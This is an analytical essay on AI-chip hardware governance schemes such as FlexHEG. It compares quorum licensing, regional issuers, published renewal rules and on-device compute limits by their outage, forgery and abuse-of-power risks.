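On these assumptions, 2-of-3 has a lower forgery risk and less downtime than a single issuer, while 3-of-3 makes forgery nearly impossible but triples the downtime. Owners with spare licenses could keep running through most short failures, but a permanently lost key is more serious. If each key has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a year, a 3-of-3 scheme has about a 3 percent chance of losing the ability to issue licenses at all, compared with 0.03 percent for 2-of-3.

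Mistaken refusals follow the same pattern. If each signer wrongly refuses one weekly renewal in a thousand, the yearly risk of a mistaken refusal is 5 percent under a single issuer, 14 percent under 3-of-3, and less than 0.02 percent under 2-of-3. These figures assume that the signers judge each request independently. If all three rely on the same faulty record of who owns the chip, they will make the same mistake.

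Checking the extra signatures would add little work for a chip that renews its license only every few days. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) tested a similar rule for installing robot software and found that checking three signatures took about two and a half times as long as checking one. Producing the signatures could be harder. A 2-of-3 rule would double the load in Petrie's security-block example to at least 46,000 signatures a second, and a chip would have to reach two issuers after every restart.

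### When the signers fail together

The figures for 2-of-3 depend heavily on the signers failing at different times. Suppose that each is still down for about 1 percent of the time, but that half of this comes from a bug in software they all use. The 2-of-3 scheme would then be unable to issue licenses for about 44 hours a year, 17 times as long as before. (The 3-of-3 scheme would actually improve, from 260 hours to 174, because more of the failures would overlap.)

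Shared software also makes it easier to steal several keys at once. If one key theft in ten exploited a flaw that exposed all three keys, the yearly chance of forged licenses under 2-of-3 would rise from 3 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. If the three governments rented servers from the same cloud company, an outage like Amazon's in October 2025 could take all of those servers offline.

Threshold signatures would save work on the chip but could make this worse. The signers jointly produce one signature, so the chip has only one to check, but they have to run a shared procedure to set up the key and sign with it. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* rejects this method for its own system partly because it would tie all the signers together. Separate signatures take more space but let each signer use its own software, servers and staff.

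Governments that share control can also withhold their signatures together for political reasons. If the United States and two close allies shared control under a 2-of-3 rule, the United States could cut off an owner by persuading just one ally to join it in withholding signatures. Allies often coordinate sanctions, so an owner that one of them distrusts may soon lose the others' signatures too.

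Rival governments would be more independent signers but would agree less often. If the signers were the United States, China and a neutral country, a 1-of-3 rule would let China license smuggled chips itself, which would defeat American export controls. A 3-of-3 rule would let the United States and China stop each other's data centers. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the neutral country would settle every dispute and come under heavy pressure from both sides.

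### Vetoes over rules and over chips

Aarne and Petrie's main safeguard against abuse of power is to require a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, to agree unanimously to any new rule. Smaller states could share one vote. An operating license, by contrast, would need only one major state's signature.

These two thresholds are more consistent than they seem, because Aarne and Petrie would make it hard in both cases to impose new restrictions on an owner. If a state vetoes a new rule, the old one stays in force and chips keep running, whereas a state that could veto licenses could stop chips.

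The proposal also calls for firmware updates to expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody can keep using outdated rules. But if the approvers couldn't agree on the next update, every device would lock down, so a veto over the rules would also be the power to shut down the devices. An approver that had secretly found a way around its own chips' restrictions could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's chips.

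Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers extend the current update. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers. If an extension needed a majority of three blocs, two of them could threaten to withhold it unless the third met their demands, although the two blocs' own chips would stop too. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting secret extensions with attestation, or with signing devices that number everything they sign, but leave the details to later research.

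A quorum can also agree to abuse its power. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country. A ban on naming particular countries wouldn't prevent this, because the rule would formally apply to everyone. If passing a rule takes k of n votes, a country would need n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. (Their report gives n − k, which is one too few.) Major powers would therefore insist on a veto, but they might accept a weaker position if they weren't sure which of them the others would target.

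Control over the list of signers matters even more, because in Petrie and Aarne's scheme an update can change who may approve future updates. Unless such a change needed a higher threshold, k signers could remove all the others and take permanent control. The scheme allows different thresholds for different updates, so a designer could require unanimity for changes to the list, but then one hostile or missing signer could prevent its own replacement.

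The 2024 report said that FlexHEG wouldn't let governments interfere with particular chips whenever they liked. That fairly describes rules that apply equally to every device, but not the operating licenses in the 2025 series, which can target a single owner.

### Regional issuers

Each government could license the chips in its own territory instead of sharing one system. Aarne and Petrie mention this as one way to set up operating licenses. A French hospital's chips would then depend on licenses from France or the European Union, and the US government couldn't stop them by withholding a signature.

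Regional issuers would limit how far a failure spreads, but they wouldn't make failures less frequent for a particular owner. If ten issuers each served 100,000 chips and were each down 1 percent of the time, an ordinary failure would affect 100,000 chips instead of a million, but every owner would still face about 88 hours of downtime a year. Letting the issuers stand in for one another would nearly eliminate the downtime, but any one of the ten keys could then unlock every chip. If each key had a 0.1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one would be stolen that year would be about 1 percent.

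The local government would gain power over its own companies, newspapers and universities, and it might also protect smugglers. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem," in which a government reports chips as lost and then uses them in secret. Proof that the missing chips had received no licenses could reassure other countries. With regional issuers, the suspected government would have to provide that proof, and Petrie and colleagues note that proving that nobody issued a license is harder than proving that somebody did.

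### Published rules for renewal

An issuer could also publish exact conditions for renewal and promise to sign every request that meets them. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever sets a rule can't easily single out one user if the rule is the same for everyone. An owner who was wrongly refused could show a court the published conditions and the request, which would be much easier than proving an official acted in bad faith.

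Published rules don't protect against a broken server or a stolen key. Applying them also depends on facts that somebody has to supply, such as whether a chip is missing or who really owns a company, so an official who can't change the rules may still be able to alter the records of those facts. If software applies the rules automatically, one mistake in a rule could make it refuse licenses to thousands of owners at once.

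The issuer could also change the rules later. A ratchet, which allows rules only to become more permissive, is one protection against this. Aarne and Petrie note that designers could get much the same effect by never forcing owners to install updates, since owners would install only the ones that helped them. But a regulator who discovered a dangerous loophole then couldn't close it on existing chips.

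### Rules the chip checks itself

If the device could enforce a rule by itself, it might not need operating licenses. The best-developed example is a limit on how much computation goes into training one AI model. In Petrie and Aarne's sketch, each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of the counts for every chip that contributed to that data. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip so that it doesn't count the same work twice. Training would stop once the counts in the log added up to the limit. For a million chips, the log would take about 30 megabytes.

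This design would have no license server that could fail and no license key to steal, and an official couldn't cut off one company while leaving its competitor alone. But a developer could save a half-trained model, reload it as ordinary data, and restart the count. To prevent that, Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect incoming data, or that the device delay it, perhaps for months. Auditors would bring back some reliance on an outside party, and a long delay would seriously inconvenience lawful developers.

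On-device rules are a poor substitute for licenses in controlling exports. A chip can detect that it has been smuggled only if it can estimate its location, which requires responses from trusted servers. Petrie and colleagues would let chips contact servers run by several states without revealing their identities, which would make it harder to disable one owner's chips. But a chip that must prove its location would still stop working if every server were unreachable.

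A chip also can't observe its user's intentions. As Petrie and colleagues explain, the same search for software flaws could help someone repair a system or attack it. In the original FlexHEG vision, chips would enforce all the rules themselves, report nothing, and permanently forbid abusive updates. Petrie and colleagues now consider this probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Forbidding abusive updates would require precise definitions of terms such as "kill switch" and a layer of firmware that nobody could correct.

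They conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original idea is probably to use the devices only to verify claims, with no forced updates. Owners could also make binding commitments by locking their own chips into a rule for a fixed period, perhaps in exchange for a rival doing the same. This conclusion is good evidence against relying on licenses because it comes from people who want hardware governance to work. But verification alone would not stop a smuggled chip from running.

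Firmware updates are still a weak point if they expire. They are easier to deliver than operating licenses, because one signed file could serve every device of the same type and anyone could host a copy. A 15-hour server failure would therefore matter little, but a failure to agree on the next update could stop all the devices.

| Arrangement | Outages | Takeover by outsiders | Misuse by those in control |
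|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of several signers | Much rarer | Forgery easier; destroying every key harder | Harder to cut off an owner; easier to license a smuggler |
| Two of three signers | Rarer if failures are independent | Forgery harder, unless the keys share a weakness | Two signers can still agree to cut off an owner |
| Every signer | More frequent | Forgery hardest; losing one key stops renewals | Any signer can cut off an owner |
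| Regional issuers | As frequent for each owner, but less widespread | Limited to one region | Less foreign pressure; more local power |
| Published renewal rules | No change | No change | Fewer arbitrary refusals; bad rules affect everyone |
| On-device rules without licenses | No license server to fail, but updates may expire | No license key to steal; firmware keys still matter | Harder to target one owner; groups remain exposed |

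### One manufacturer behind several governments

Shared licensing achieves little if one manufacturer can still replace the firmware. Suppose that each year thieves have a 3-in-a-million chance of gaining the ability to forge licenses under a 2-of-3 rule, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of stealing the firmware key. Their chance of getting past the lock is still about 1 in 1,000, almost the same as with one issuer. The manufacturer could also stop the chips from working with a bad update, even if every government had signed the chips' licenses.

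FlexHEG deals with part of this by requiring a quorum to sign the guarantee processor's firmware. That protection would be weakest in the versions companies could deliver soonest. Petrie and Aarne suggest that existing parts, such as the chip's own controllers or its network hardware, might do the guarantee processor's job after a firmware update. But secure boot would still accept the manufacturer's signature, so a quorum of governments could approve such an update but could not stop the manufacturer from issuing another.

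A separate guarantee processor wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the AI chip next to it has its own firmware. The AI chip's manufacturer could still disable the chip unless the guarantee processor also blocked unapproved updates to it.

Petrie's security blocks avoid this by wiring the public keys into the chip. With quorum signing, the wiring would also fix the list of signers for the chip's whole life. If one of three signing governments lost its key, nobody could add a replacement, so a 2-of-3 scheme would become 2-of-2 and either remaining government could block every license.

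### What nobody has built

Ansari gives the lowest readiness rating, "speculative," to a close relative of quorum licensing that requires several parties to sign before a large training run can begin. Ansari compares it to the rule that two people must authorize a nuclear launch and finds no prototype. Designs for sharing the power to disable chips are also still concepts, without detailed engineering.

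Ansari lists several open questions. One is how the signers would manage their keys. The 2024 FlexHEG report also left this for later work, along with what to do if someone stole or deleted a key. Another is what happens when a signer doesn't respond. If silence counts as refusal, any signer whose approval is needed can block a license by stalling, just as a single issuer could. If silence counts as consent, an attacker can get a license without a government's approval by knocking its server offline.

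It is also unclear who would choose the signers. Three agencies appointed by one president would satisfy a 3-of-3 rule but give owners little protection against that president. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how much delay the approvals would cause.

Parts of FlexHEG have been prototyped. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated an AI chip that needs licenses from several governments. The robot-software test shows that a computer can easily count signatures, but it didn't test whether rival states could reach an agreement.

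*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to hardware governance is adoption rather than technical feasibility. Given Ansari's ratings, this understates the engineering problem, but the paper is right to ask why leading AI nations would agree. It answers that chipmakers would prefer one international standard to several national ones, and that countries with export controls would gain a more precise tool than an embargo.

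Those are reasons to agree on a common design, but they give the United States little reason to share the signing power. It can already restrict exports of Nvidia's chips on its own. Under a 2-of-3 or 3-of-3 rule, it would need other governments' signatures to keep American data centers running, and under a 1-of-3 rule it couldn't prevent another signer from licensing smuggled chips. It would probably accept such terms only in return for something comparable, such as a say over China's chips, which would require China to accept the same loss of control.
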